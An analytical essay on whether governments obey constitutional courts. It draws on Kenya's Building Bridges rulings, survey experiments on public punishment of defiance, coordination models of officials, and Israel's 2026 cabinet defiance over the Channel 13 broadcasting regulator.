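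Justice Mohammed Ibrahim, the lone dissenter on the doctrine, held that only the people, using their original power to make a constitution, could change its fundamental features. His position, which the lower courts shared, is awkward because if this power lies outside the constitution, it is not obvious why a court that the constitution created should decide how the people exercise it.

After rejecting the doctrine, the court still had to decide whether Kenyatta had used the wrong route. Six justices held that a president may not start a popular initiative. Article 257 does not mention presidents, so the majority relied on the clause's purpose and on the wider effort in 2010 to limit presidential power. Justice Njoki Ndungu dissented, finding no historical evidence that the constitution's drafters meant to exclude the president, who has political rights like any other Kenyan and a duty to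 promote national unity. She has a good case on a literal reading, but a president who can appoint the amendments' drafters by official notice is not in the same position as other citizens.

Justice Isaac Lenaola agreed with the majority about the rule, but did not think Kenyatta had started this initiative. He and Ndungu therefore voted to uphold the bill, and the final vote was five to two against it. Nation reported that only three justices found Kenyatta was the promoter, while two disagreed and two abstained. The Judiciary of Kenya's summary records Lenaola as the only dissenter on that question, which fits the court's orders better.

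| Question | High Court, May 2021 | Court of Appeal, August 2021 | Supreme Court, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the basic structure doctrine apply? | Yes, 5–0 | Yes, 6–1 | No, 6–1 |
| May a president start a popular initiative? | No, 5–0 | No, 7–0 | No, 6–1 |
| Was there enough public participation? | No | No | Yes for the bill as a whole, 4–3; no for the 70 new constituencies, 7–0 |
| Can people bring civil suits against a sitting president? | Yes, for breaches of the constitution, 5–0 | Yes, for breaches of the constitution, 6–1 | No, not over official acts, 7–0 |
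| Is the bill constitutional? | No, 5–0 | No, 7–0 | No, 5–2 |

The justices split most closely over public participation. The lower courts had criticised the promoters partly for publishing their reports only online and not in Kiswahili. Four justices found the consultation sufficient for most of the bill. All seven agreed that the public had no say on the 70 constituencies, which the promoters added late.

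The Supreme Court also reversed the ruling that people could sue Kenyatta while he was in office. The case against the bill could still continue, because the petitioners had also sued the attorney general and others. Six justices found that the commission had enough members after all, because it had the three that the constitution required, although a statute required five. After the appeals, most of the High Court's reasons no longer stood, and the case against the package as a whole rested on who had started it. Rothenberger (2022), in *The Kenyan Supreme Court Writes a New chapter in the History*, reports that some experts called the judgment pragmatic and politically astute.

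### Whether the court really gave up the power to review amendments

The legal scholar Gautam Bhatia doubts that the six-to-one vote against the basic structure doctrine was as decisive as it looks. In *The Kenyan Supreme Court's BBI Judgment* (The Elephant, 2022), he finds that several justices in the majority kept some version of the idea under another name.

The clearest example is Justice Smokin Wanjala, who dismissed the basic structure as "no doctrine" and at best a heuristic, but then wrote that "courts of law cannot shut their eyes" to an amendment that could subvert the constitution. Bhatia thinks this is effectively basic structure review. Lenaola distinguished amending the constitution from replacing it, and wrote that replacing it would require the four steps. Deputy Chief Justice Philomena Mwilu reserved the right to intervene against clear threats to the constitution's design,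 but did not say what procedure would then apply.

Whether a change amends or replaces a constitution does not depend on the change's length. Bhatia points out that one sentence can turn a multi-party democracy into a one-party state. If a politician put such a sentence through the amendment procedure, a court would have to decide whether it was really an amendment.

In a shorter article, *Basic Structure and Tiered Amendment Processes*, Bhatia (2022) counts at least four justices who would review an attempt to replace the constitution by amendment: Ibrahim, Mwilu, Lenaola and Wanjala. In his longer analysis, he also places Justice William Ouko close to this group, because Ouko considered whether the bill would replace essential features of the constitution and called the lower courts' view of it "overkill". Ndungu clearly took the opposite view, that the ordinary procedure covers every possible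 change, and Koome left the question open.

Bhatia is persuasive about what the justices wrote, but less persuasive about its consequences. None of them needed these remarks to decide the case, and the formal order states that the doctrine does not apply. A future court could still rely on the remarks, but a government could cite the order in response. For now, it is clear that a Kenyan president must not start a popular initiative, but much less clear what an amendment may contain.

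Even the rule about presidents may be easy to get around. Kenyatta's official appointments made his role obvious, but a more careful successor could encourage supporters to propose the same changes without appointing anyone. Judge Francis Tuiyott warned of this in the Court of Appeal. Courts would then have to decide how much encouragement turns a citizens' campaign into a president's.

### How the politicians and the commission responded

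Kenyatta and his allies attacked the High Court's judgment but did not try to hold the referendum anyway. In a national holiday speech on 1 June 2021, he complained that judges had tested the country's constitutional limits, first by annulling his election in 2017 and then by obstructing BBI. That month he left six judges out of a long-delayed round of appointments. Civil society organisations had already objected to "unwarranted attacks on the Judiciary" in a joint statement that Transparency International Kenya (2021) published a week after the ruling.

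The government and the electoral commission appealed. When they lost in the Court of Appeal in August, Attorney General Paul Kariuki repeated that the president had the same political rights as any other citizen, and said he would appeal to the Supreme Court. Odinga also disagreed with the ruling, but said it was time to move on, with a general election a year away. Ruto welcomed the rulings, which had stopped a bill he opposed.

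The commission never held the referendum. Its role was essential because the constitution gives it the job of organising the vote. The High Court had addressed its central order to the commission instead of to Kenyatta. After the Supreme Court's judgment, Kenyatta's government did not try to proceed without the commission. JURIST's *Kenya Supreme Court invalidates constitutional amendment bill* notes that the judgment ended the plan months before the August 2022 election. Ruto won that election, defeating Odinga, whom Kenyatta had endorsed.

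Rothenberger observed that politicians could revive the package, since it had failed mainly on procedure. Some of its ideas came back in 2023, when, after opposition protests, a committee drawn from Ruto's and Odinga's coalitions recommended constitutional offices for the leader of the opposition and a prime cabinet secretary. The second post was similar to that of prime minister in the BBI bill. Ruto and Odinga agreed in March 2025 to carry out the committee's report. Odinga died that October, before any amendment to the 2010 constitution had taken effect.

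## The view that public support makes defiance costly

Israeli and Kenyan ministers attacked the rulings against them, but neither government acted as if it had won. One explanation is that politicians fear voters. If enough people respect a court, a government that openly ignores it will lose votes, so the judges don't need police to enforce their rulings.

The political scientist Georg Vanberg made this argument in a passage that Driscoll and Nelson quote in *The Costs of Court Curbing* (2023). He argued that politicians obey judges because they would lose too much by attacking a court or ignoring its decisions, not because they gain anything from obeying. "Public support provides a shield for judicial independence," he wrote. Elsewhere he suggested that such support might be enough to protect a court, though other things could too.

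Public support for a court has to survive rulings that people dislike. In *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, a doctoral thesis on Germany's constitutional court, Krehbiel (2016) explains a distinction that James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, two leading researchers on attitudes to courts, use between two kinds of support. "Specific support" is approval of what a court has decided, while "diffuse support" is acceptance of the court as a legitimate institution, including by people who think it decided wrongly. A court that strikes down a popular law can count only on diffuse support.

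Governments sometimes defy even a respected court. Vanberg, who studied the German court, argued that this happens because voters can punish only the defiance they notice. Jeffrey Staton, who studied Mexico's Supreme Court, added that judges can make defiance easier to notice by publicising their rulings.

### When defiance pays

On this view, a government defies a ruling when B > pC, where B is what it gains by defying, p is the probability that the public notices, and C is what it loses if the public notices.

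Suppose B is 10 and C is 40, on an arbitrary scale of political value. Nobody has measured these values for a real government. If p is 0.2, the expected loss is 8, so the government can expect to gain 2 by defying. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is 20, and the government does better by obeying. The two choices are equal at p = 0.25, which is B divided by C.

This explains how a court can win one case and lose another with no change in its popularity. Public attention does not always deter defiance, because if C is smaller than B, the government gains by defying the court even when everyone is watching.

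Most of the difficulty lies in C. A voter who disapproves of defiance will vote against the government only if she cares more about defiance than about taxes or the party she has always supported, and has another candidate she can accept. Vanberg recognised that many voters have to do this together, and settle on the same challenger, before a government loses office.

### How judges can make defiance easier to see

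Krehbiel argues in his thesis that judges can raise p by holding open hearings. Journalists can cover a hearing before the court rules, so more people already know about the dispute when the government has to respond. His example is a 2010 case in which the plaintiff argued that professors' salaries in the German state of Hesse were unconstitutionally low. The state and federal governments both wanted to keep the salary law, and the court depended on them to carry out any ruling against it. Few voters follow professors' pay, so the governments could have expected to ignore such a ruling without attracting much attention.

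Krehbiel built a formal model of when judges should hold hearings and tested it on German cases from 1983 to 2013. He concluded that the court uses hearings to deal with possible noncompliance. This evidence is indirect because it shows that judges act as though public attention protects them, and they could be wrong.

Clear judgments should help for a similar reason. If a judgment says who must do what, anyone can check whether it has happened. After the Israeli court ruled against Aryeh Deri's appointment in January 2023, Netanyahu could not have hidden whether Deri was still a minister. Compliance with the January 2024 judgment is harder to check because that judgment restored a legal standard. A government could disregard the standard through many separate decisions, each of which a minister could defend as reasonable.

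### Experiments in which a government ignores a court

The most direct evidence comes from *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, a 2025 book by Amanda Driscoll, Jay Krehbiel and Michael Nelson. They described its design to the political scientist Matt Grossmann in *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* (Grossmann 2025). They ran survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland during the COVID-19 pandemic, when all four governments were testing the limits of their powers in response to similar problems.

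Respondents read about an executive with a legally doubtful plan, such as approving a vaccine before it had passed the required checks. The researchers randomly varied whether the constitutional court had upheld the plan or struck it down. The executive went ahead either way, and respondents then gave their opinion. Because of the random assignment, a difference between the groups can be attributed to the court's ruling.

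American and German respondents were less willing to accept the plan when the court had struck it down. Penn State's *Professor's new book examines public perceptions of independent courts* reports that the ruling made no difference in any of the Hungarian or Polish experiments. The book's explanation is that voters punish defiance only if they see the court as independent and also value the rule of law. In 2021, when the Hungarian and Polish surveys took place, both countries were prominent cases of governments weakening their courts.

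Nelson told Grossmann that the effect in the United States "isn't enormous" and appears only among some people. Court approval also did not make a controversial policy noticeably more popular.

The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because countries were not randomly assigned independent courts, and Hungary and Poland differ from Germany and the United States in many other ways. The experiments also set p to 1, because every respondent learned of the ruling and of the defiance. A real government would try to keep both quiet, or would tell voters at length why the judges were wrong.

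*Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders* (2021) examines a less dramatic kind of disobedience in Colombia, where people can use a procedure called the *tutela* to ask a judge to order a state body to stop violating their rights. State bodies do not always comply. The study first tracked such orders to estimate how often state bodies disobey, then showed respondents the estimated rate in three survey experiments, with online samples built to match the national population. Respondents found the rate highly unacceptable, whatever mitigating circumstances the researchers mentioned. This counts against the worry that people who learn how often officials ignore judges will come to regard it as normal. How strongly respondents reacted depended on what they had expected.

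The Colombian result supports the first half of the theory, that people mind when officials ignore judges. It is weaker evidence for the second half, that voters will punish politicians for it. People can call something unacceptable in a survey without acting on it, and when the failures are spread across many state agencies, voters have no single politician to blame.

### What party loyalty does to the penalty

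In *The Costs of Court Curbing*, Driscoll and Nelson tested whether Americans would give up a politician they otherwise liked to protect the Supreme Court. The politicians in the study attacked the court's powers rather than defying a ruling, so the results concern retaliation. They are still relevant to defiance because, in Vanberg's theory, the same voters prevent both.

In August 2021 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans for the first experiment. They read about a senator who supported a plan to stop the court from deciding cases on controversial issues such as abortion, opposed the plan, or only issued a statement honouring the court. When respondents did not know the senator's party, their support for him, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.14 lower if he backed the plan than if he opposed it. This penalty was smaller, but still present, when he belonged to the respondent's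 own party. It came almost entirely from the third of respondents who thought most highly of the court.

Respondents then divided $1,000 in campaign donations among the senator, his opponent and an unrelated Senate race. If they did not know the senator's party, they gave him $132 less for attacking the court and gave his opponent roughly that much more. If he belonged to their own party, they gave him $104 less, but only $29 of that went to his opponent and the rest went to the other race. They withheld money from their own side but gave little of it to the other side, and a government can usually withstand that loss.

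The second experiment, with 1,000 people in November 2019, was more like a real election. Respondents chose between pairs of candidates who differed in party, several policies and their attitude to the court.

| What the candidate offered | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Belongs to the respondent's party | about +25 |
| Supports background checks for gun buyers, or protection of LGBT people from discrimination | +13 to +15 |
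| Supports curbing the court | about −4 |
| Supports curbing the court, judged by the court's strongest supporters | −15 |

Among the other two-thirds of respondents, attacking the court made no clear difference. Driscoll and Nelson point out that half of the winners in open-seat races for Congress take more than 60% of the vote, so most of them could lose four points and still win. American politicians also appear to have concluded that they can attack the courts and still win elections. Driscoll and Nelson cite a count of 378 provisions removing jurisdiction from the federal courts that Congress passed between 1943 and 2005, and several Democrats campaigned in the 2020 presidential primaries on changing the Supreme Court's size or its judges' terms.

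Courts may still have some advantage over other public bodies. In *Are courts "different?"* (2023), Driscoll and Nelson told 1,586 Americans about a senator who wanted to take a policy area away from either the Supreme Court or the Department of Education. Targeting the court lowered his rating by 0.06 more on a scale from 0 to 1. But the difference was clear only when he belonged to the party opposing the respondent's, and it disappeared when the researchers looked at voting intention alone. If this holds more widely, a reviewer that is not a court can expect even less public protection than a court.

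In these experiments, the public penalty for defiance that Vanberg's theory relies on is small. Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming (2024), in *Executives Strike Back*, found that defiance can instead win support. Their American respondents became more favourable to executives who refuse to comply after reading that an executive of their own party was offended by recent Supreme Court decisions and was threatening to ignore future ones. Respondents were also more likely to vote for a candidate who had ignored a decision that harmed their party.

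This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 book, whose experiments also varied the executive's party and found that partisanship did not cancel the effect of a ruling. The results probably differ because of the subject of the dispute. A rule about approving vaccines is not obviously associated with either party, whereas Montgomery and colleagues asked about decisions that had hurt the respondent's own side. A government that loses a major constitutional case will usually be in the second situation, since it can tell its supporters that the judges took something from them.

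Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson studied the question again in early 2025, while American courts were blocking many of President Trump's actions. Democrats did not think worse of him for ignoring a court, because they already opposed what he was doing. Only Republicans had support to withdraw, and Nelson told Grossmann that not many of them were upset by challenges to the rule of law. Penn State's article adds that Democrats and Republicans had been equally committed to the rule of law but may since have begun to diverge, though the data are preliminary.

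### When attention makes things worse

Publicity no longer protects a court if voters reward the government for defying it. *Public Awareness and the Behavior of Unpopular Courts* (Krehbiel 2021) argues that when a court lacks strong support, public awareness gives the government an electoral reason to defy it. The paper's analysis of rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union fits this argument.

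The earlier calculation shows why. The gain from defiance, B, is still 10 below, and each entry is the government's expected net gain or loss.

| How voters react if they notice | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty (C = 40) | +2 | −10 |
| Weak penalty (C = 15) | +7 | +2.5 |
| Reward (C = −10) | +12 | +15 |

More attention turns the government's gain from defiance into a loss when the penalty is strong, but the government still gains at both levels of attention when the penalty is weak. In the last row, defiance becomes more attractive as more people notice it. An open hearing that protects a popular court could therefore harm an unpopular one. The relevant measure of popularity is the court's standing among the government's own supporters, not its national average.

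### Kenya: high support in principle, large swings in practice

Kenyans, like people in much of Africa, express strong support for courts in general terms. In Afrobarometer surveys of 34 African countries between 2014 and 2016, 68% said that presidents should always follow the law and court rulings, including ones they consider mistaken. In the United States, 76% gave that answer to a similar question in February 2020. Across five Kenyan surveys between 2003 and 2016, supporters of the government and of the opposition trusted the courts about equally.

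These figures come from *Can Democratic Principles Protect High Courts from Partisan Backlash?* (2021), in which Bartels, Horowitz and Kramon then tested how well such support holds up under pressure. They interviewed 2,468 Kenyans in October 2017, shortly after the Supreme Court had annulled Kenyatta's victory over Odinga. They ran a second round of interviews in June and July 2018, after the court had upheld Kenyatta's win in the repeat election, so each side had by then won once and lost once before the same judges. They analysed the answers of 1,127 people who took part both times.

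The main measure of support for the court combined six questions, including whether the president may ignore rulings he disagrees with and whether Kenya might be better off without the court. On a scale from 0 to 1, Odinga's supporters scored 0.12 higher than Kenyatta's after the first ruling. After the second ruling, their support fell by 0.09 relative to that of Kenyatta's supporters. On the narrower question of the court's power over elections, the relative fall was 0.19.

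Among Odinga's supporters in Kenya, those who scored highest on support for the rule of law turned against the court most. Gibson and Caldeira's view implies that these people should have been steadier in their support. Gibson, Caldeira and a colleague had argued that even *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that settled the 2000 American presidential election, barely affected loyalty to the Supreme Court. Bartels and colleagues suggest that people who strongly support the rule of law follow politics more closely and care more about who wins. Those in Kenya may also have seen the second ruling as a failure to uphold the law, in which case turning against the court was consistent with their commitment.

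Support remained moderate after the drop. Odinga's supporters still averaged above 0.60 after the ruling against their side, and Kenyatta's had averaged 0.53 after the ruling against theirs. The six questions did not fit together very well statistically, but separate checks on each gave broadly similar results. Bartels and colleagues also note that these moderate scores mean a substantial number of people would tolerate attacks on the court or disobedience to it. In the first round, 46% of respondents agreed that the government should sometimes be able to ignore the law to solve important social or economic problems.

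The survey also gives a rough idea of p. Almost 80% of the people interviewed twice could not recall news of any other court ruling in the seven to nine months between interviews. Most rulings seem to go unnoticed, even in a country whose judges had just annulled a presidential election.

Voters probably noticed the Building Bridges rulings, but it is unclear how many would have punished Kenyatta for ignoring them. By 2021 he and Odinga were allies, so the leaders of both camps in the 2017 election had lost in court. If their supporters had sided with them against the judges, as the survey suggests many would have, the penalty for defiance would have been small. Ruto's supporters had a reason to defend the judges, but most of them already opposed the bill.

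Kenyatta could not run again, so he had no votes of his own to lose. Odinga did have votes to lose, and a year before the election he said it was time to move on. This fits the theory, though he might have said it anyway because he had a campaign to prepare. Voters also had more direct power over the plan, because it needed their approval in a referendum. If the government had defied the courts to hold one, it would have given voters a reason to reject the plan.

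### Israel: protests without a test

After months of mass protest in Israel, anyone who followed the news would have noticed a refusal to obey the court over Amendment No. 3. The protests also showed that many people would give up their evenings to defend the court's powers, which is a more convincing sign of commitment than a survey answer.

The protests are weaker evidence about defiance, because the protesters were opposing bills that would limit the court, and no government had yet refused to obey a judgment about those bills. The results were also mixed, since the coalition suspended its bill on judicial appointments but still passed Amendment No. 3. If most protesters already opposed the coalition, then, like the American Democrats in the 2025 survey, they had no votes to withdraw from it.

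The coalition's own voters could have done more damage. Amendment No. 3 passed with 64 votes in a parliament of 120, so the loss of four seats would have ended the majority. A penalty too small to trouble most members of Congress could therefore bring down an Israeli government. But a discontented supporter of one coalition party can switch to another, much as the American respondents sent their money to a different race, and then the coalition as a whole loses nothing.

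The Deri ruling is the better case for the theory. The weekly protests had started by then, the order was simple, and Netanyahu obeyed it quickly. But the attorney general had also told him to obey it, so fear of voters is not the only possible reason he did.

The war and the emergency government came before the ruling on Amendment No. 3, so nobody can tell from what followed whether voters would have punished defiance in peacetime, or whether Netanyahu expected them to. The protests make it plausible that, without the war, defiance in the autumn of 2023 would have been politically damaging.

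The cabinet's open defiance of a different order in July 2026 is harder for the theory to explain. It came about three months before an election, when voters are best able to punish a government and the longest-serving politicians are most careful not to anger them. Ministers may have misjudged the public, but they evidently did not expect to lose much by defying the order. The American experiments suggest they could even have hoped to gain among their own supporters.

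## The view that officials and outside parties decide whether a ruling takes effect

On this view, a court's ruling takes effect if enough of the people a government depends on, inside and outside the state, follow the court instead of the government. A minister who wants to ignore a ruling needs other people to issue licences, transfer money or print ballot papers. The minister needs their help well before the next election, which is voters' only chance to punish the government.

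Kenya's Building Bridges case fits this view well, since only the electoral commission could hold the referendum, and it stopped when the courts told it to. The view can also explain why some rulings fail. President Lincoln could ignore Chief Justice Taney in 1861 because the general holding John Merryman took his orders from the president. It is harder to explain why officials would side with judges, who cannot promote or dismiss them, against ministers, who often can.

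### Why officials watch one another

The political scientist Barry Weingast gave an influential answer in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, and the ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. If he abuses one group and only that group resists, it fails and is worse off for having tried. If both resist, he loses power. But citizens disagree about what counts as an abuse, so neither group can be sure the other will join in, and the ruler can buy off one group with a share of what he takes from the other. Weingast argued that a constitution helps by publicly setting limits on the ruler in advance, so each group knows what the other will treat as an abuse.

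Weingast's model is about citizens and includes no judges, but its reasoning also applies to officials. Suppose a government needs ten officials to carry out a plan, and the plan collapses if most of them refuse. An official who refuses when few others do will probably lose her job. One who goes along with a plan that then collapses may face an inquiry. The table gives an official's losses in each case on an invented scale.

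| | Enough others follow the court | Too few others follow the court |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the court | 0 | −8 |
| She follows the government | −4 | 0 |

Let q be the probability she assigns to enough others following the court. Her expected loss is 8(1 − q) if she follows the court and 4q if she follows the government. She does better by following the court when 8(1 − q) < 4q, that is, when q is above two-thirds.

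Before any ruling, all ten officials may privately think the plan unlawful, but none of them knows what the others think. If each puts q, the chance that the others will refuse, at 0.5, she expects to lose 4 by refusing and 2 by going along, so all ten carry out a plan that none of them considers legal. Then a court voids the plan. Each official hears about it and knows that the others have heard too, so q rises to, say, 0.8. Each now expects to lose 1.6 by refusing and 3.2 by going along, so all ten refuse. Their opinion of the plan hasn't changed, but each now thinks the others are more likely to refuse.

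A ruling can do this only if officials read it the same way, which is a reason for judges to write clearly and avoid close votes. But a government can make announcements too. If the whole cabinet declares a ruling void, officials may lower their estimate of q again, and the model does not predict whose announcement they will believe. It has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody follows the court and one in which nobody does. That makes the argument easy to fit to any case afterwards, so it needs evidence about what officials actually expected and did.

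### Enforcement by exclusion

Parties outside the state can also help a ruling take effect. *Outcasting* (2011), by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, responds to the old doubt about whether international law is really law. It points out that a legal system without a police force can enforce its rules by denying violators the benefits of cooperation, which it calls outcasting. The medieval Church excommunicated offenders and expected other Christians to avoid them. Under the rules of the Universal Postal Union, if a country obstructs mail passing through it, other members may stop exchanging mail with it. If a country loses a trade dispute and does not comply, the World Trade Organization can authorise the winner to withdraw trade concessions.

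The World Trade Organization decides who has broken the rules and leaves retaliatory tariffs to its members. Those members must be willing to bear some cost, because raising tariffs makes imports more expensive for their own consumers. The violator must also want the market access they are withholding.

Outcasting can work with much less agreement than Weingast's argument requires. If a government needs to borrow, a few large lenders refusing to lend may be enough. But a government can also withhold the many benefits it controls, such as licences, contracts and legal recognition, from people who follow a court. Israel's cabinet tried this in July 2026.

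### Two councils for one regulator

The Second Authority for Television and Radio regulates Israel's commercial broadcasters, and its governing council must approve any change in a channel's control. According to IsraelInfo's *Второе управление разрешило продать 13 канал фонду Раппопорта*, the billionaire Len Blavatnik signed a preliminary agreement on 13 March 2026 to sell control of Channel 13 to a group led by Assaf Rappaport, a founder of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Later that month the government appointed a new council on the initiative of Communications Minister Shlomo Karhi.

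The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the government wanted to block the sale. Journalists' organisations, Channel 12 News and the Movement for Quality Government, which had been the lead petitioner over Amendment No. 3, asked the Supreme Court to cancel the appointments. *How a High Court order on TV regulation escalated* (Bandel, 2026) reports their argument that the government had rushed the process, ignored conflicts of interest and chosen people with political ties. Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara largely agreed. She told the court that the flaws in the process were fundamental and justified cancelling the decisions, and asked it to send the matter back to the committee that vets appointments.

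The court suspended the new council while it considered the case and left in place the old one, which the previous government had appointed. Seven members of the old council then resigned. The council can legally act only when two-thirds of its members are in office, so the resignations threatened to leave Israel's commercial broadcasters without a working regulator and Channel 13 without anyone to approve its sale. The Jerusalem Post's *Second Authority Council clash not yet a constitutional crisis* reports that most of the seven had applied to serve on the government's new council. This resembles Weingast's ruler buying off one group to defeat the other, although the members may have had their own reasons for leaving.

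On 17 June Justices Yitzhak Amit, Alex Stein and Ruth Ronen issued an interim order, which applies until the court decides the case. They wrote that affidavits from Karhi and from members who had resigned raised a "heavy suspicion" that the resignations were meant to thwart the court's earlier decisions. They kept the new council suspended and ordered the old one to continue. They also ruled that the council's quorum would be calculated without the members who had resigned.

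The ruling on the quorum reduced the number of people whose cooperation the judges needed. The members willing to work under the court's order were too few to meet the ordinary requirement, but they were enough under the ruling. This part of the order was the most open to legal objection, because the Knesset had written the two-thirds rule into a statute and the judges set it aside without declaring it invalid. But if resignations could shut down a body that a court had ordered to stay open, any minister with a few allies on a council could end a court case before the judges decided it. Stein joined the order, although he had voted in January 2024 to leave Amendment No. 3 in force, so the panel did not consist only of judges who had voted against the government in that case.

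### The cabinet's vote of 5 July

On Sunday 5 July the cabinet voted unanimously not to recognise anything the old council did while it lacked its statutory quorum. Karhi and the justice minister, Yariv Levin, had proposed the decision, and Netanyahu voted for it. The official statement read, "A ruling that contradicts the law will not be recognized" (Eichner 2026, *Israel spirals into unprecendented constitutional crisis*). Reuters reported that Netanyahu's government had never before flouted a Supreme Court ruling (Scheer 2026, *Israel government says it will defy Supreme Court ruling on media regulator*).

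The ministers presented this as a defence of the rule of law. According to i24NEWS's *Unanimously* (2026), they reasoned that the law binds courts as well as governments, and that a judgment cannot create powers the law does not grant. Karhi said that the two-thirds threshold was "not a recommendation" and that a council below it did not exist. Their argument about the statute is serious, but it does not entitle a party to a case to decide for itself that an order is void. The government could have asked the judges to reconsider or the Knesset to change the law.

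The cabinet also warned that it would reject any later claim by media companies that they had relied on the council's decisions or that it was too late to reverse a deal. Ministers seem to have understood that the order's effect depended on private parties. A buyer who expects a future government to cancel a purchase may withdraw, leaving the council with nothing to approve. Baharav-Miara called the declaration a serious attempt to undermine judicial decisions and to deter companies in the media market from relying on them.

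The government's secretary, Yossi Fuchs, soon gave a milder account, saying that the decision did not call on anyone to ignore a court order. He described it as a statement of the government's legal position, which the government would pursue through legal channels. Levin also promised to continue by legal means. These statements are hard to reconcile with the text the cabinet had approved, which went beyond disagreement and declared decisions made under the order void. But a civil servant who wanted to follow the court could now cite the government's own secretary and deny that she was disobeying anyone.

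The declaration also left part of the order alone, since it concerned the acts of the old council and did not purport to put the suspended new council to work.

### A warning to civil servants

Two days later the same three justices replied, repeating that elected politicians and public servants must both obey the law. In a warning addressed only to public servants, they added that those who act against judicial decisions may, "in appropriate cases", lose their personal immunity from damages claims (Bandel, 2026, *High Court warns government*). Israeli law normally protects public employees from such claims over what they do in their jobs. Without that protection, an official who refused to process a company's permit, for example, might have to pay for the company's losses herself.

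Suppose the warning raises the official's loss in the earlier example from 4 to 16 if she follows the government and the court prevails, because she may now have to pay damages. She follows the court when 8(1 − q) < 16q, which means when q is above one-third. At even odds, she would previously have followed the government. Now she expects to lose 4 by following the court and 8 by following the government, so she follows the court. The size of the increase is invented, but any increase in that loss makes her more willing to follow the court.

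The justices could not make the cabinet withdraw its declaration, but they warned that individual officials could have to pay damages, and the state would normally enforce such an award like any other judgment. The warning is limited because somebody has to suffer a loss and sue, the judges did not say which cases would be appropriate, and the government could promise to cover its employees' costs. An official may also worry less about paying damages years later than about a minister who can block her promotion this month.

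Bandel wrote in his explainer that officials might eventually have to choose between the cabinet and the court. Baharav-Miara, the government's own legal adviser, had made that choice easier by telling everyone that the order was binding, so an official who followed it had a respectable legal opinion to rely on. Ministers were then trying to divide her office, which would have removed some of that support.

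### The council approves the sale

Channel 13 wrote to Yossi Fuchs that Supreme Court rulings were binding and that the council's decisions were valid. The council meanwhile examined the sale, with a team led by the regulator's acting director general, Uri Sharaf, checking who would own the channel, where the money would come from and whether the channel could keep operating. The cabinet had said it would not recognise this work, but public employees were doing it, and ministers do not appear to have ordered them to stop.

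The group of buyers had shrunk by August. Entrepreneurs from several Israeli technology companies, including Wix and Monday, had discussed joining but put in no money, which left Rappaport and his Wiz co-founder Yinon Kostika to pay for the deal alone, according to *רכישת רשת 13* (Kabir, 2026). The cabinet's threat may have frightened the others off, but they may equally not have wanted to own a struggling television channel. If the threat mattered, it came fairly close to working, because the sale then depended on two people. Google had agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in 2025, so both could afford to lose what they put into Channel 13. A buyer who had to borrow the money might have decided differently.

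On 16 September the council approved the sale. It required the buyers to disclose their sources of money, guarantee further investment in Israeli programmes, and involve more people in decisions at Merit, the foundation through which they would own the channel. IsraelInfo gives the price of the controlling stake as about $25 million, with roughly $100 million more to follow over three years.

Karhi responded on social media the same day. He mockingly congratulated the buyers, calling them gamblers, and said the decision was illegal because the council was acting unlawfully. He reminded the buyers that the government had already decided to cancel the council's decisions retroactively, and wrote that the risk was theirs. He did not announce any step to stop the transfer.

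The buyers took control anyway. *רשמית* (Boker, 2026) described the approval as making the Rappaport group the channel's official owners, and two weeks later Maariv's *טלטלה חדשה בחדשות 13* called Rappaport the owner when it reported that the head of the news division would leave after the coming election. The date the sale formally closed is unclear. The court does not appear to have issued a final judgment on the March appointments after its interim order, so it may never have settled whether the government's new council was lawful or whether judges could set the quorum aside.

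### Whether the court won or nobody tested it

One reading is that the cabinet tried to defy the court and failed. It declared the council's decisions void, but the council kept making them. The regulator's staff prepared the decision, the attorney general defended the order, and two investors spent their money as if the approval were valid. The government had a majority in the Knesset, control of the ministries and a unanimous vote, but it could not persuade these officials and investors to treat the order as void. The view predicts this outcome when enough of them expect the others to follow the court.

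Amir Fuchs, a senior researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, was more cautious the day after the vote. He said a constitutional crisis, in the narrow sense, occurs when a state authority openly refuses to carry out a final court order. The cabinet's decision, he told The Jerusalem Post, "gets us closer. But it has not crossed that line yet." He thought Israel had been in a constitutional crisis in a broader sense for years, and mentioned Levin's refusal to recognise Amit as the court's president. On his reading, the events of July amounted to a declaration about an interim order. The council's approval in September does not show what would have happened if ministers had acted on that declaration.

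Fuchs sets a demanding standard. The vote was still open defiance, since an interim order binds a government as much as a final one while it is in force. But he is right that the case was easy for the court. If ministers had tried to cut the regulator's budget, dismiss Sharaf or instruct companies and banks not to deal with the new owners, officials would have had to choose between a specific instruction and a court order. None of them appears to have faced that choice.

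The people who followed the court also had reasons that had little to do with its authority. The council members who disagreed with the order, or who wanted a seat on the new council, had already resigned, which left the ones most likely to cooperate. The buyers wanted the channel and could get it only through the court's order. According to Boker, Rappaport's people were already working at the channel during the delay and taking part in decisions, including one to dismiss a chef from a cooking programme. Investors who took over so much before the regulator had approved the sale may not have been very concerned about what the law allowed.

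The case therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a court can give legal cover to people who already want to act, and that a government's declaration may then fail to stop them. It is weaker evidence about officials who would rather obey the minister. The approval is also not necessarily safe, because a later government with a council of its own could try to carry out Karhi's threat. That government would then have to take a working television channel from owners who had been paying its staff for months, and would probably have to ask a court for help.

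### What security chiefs, unions and companies said they would do

Police officers and soldiers had no part in the dispute over Channel 13, but in a worse confrontation, the side they chose could decide the outcome. Some security chiefs hinted in advance at which side they would take. In July 2023, days after the Knesset passed Amendment No. 3, Israeli media reported that David Barnea, the head of the Mossad intelligence agency, had told his staff that he would be on the right side in a constitutional crisis. Most people took him to mean the court's side, though the reported remark was ambiguous.

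The question became more practical in March 2025, when the cabinet voted to dismiss Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. The Supreme Court suspended the dismissal within hours. Communications Minister Shlomo Karhi replied that the judges had no authority to intervene. The Israel Business Forum, which represents the heads of about 200 large companies, threatened to shut down the economy if the government ignored the order. Arnon Bar-David, head of the Histadrut, the country's main trade union federation, also warned the government not to disobey the court.

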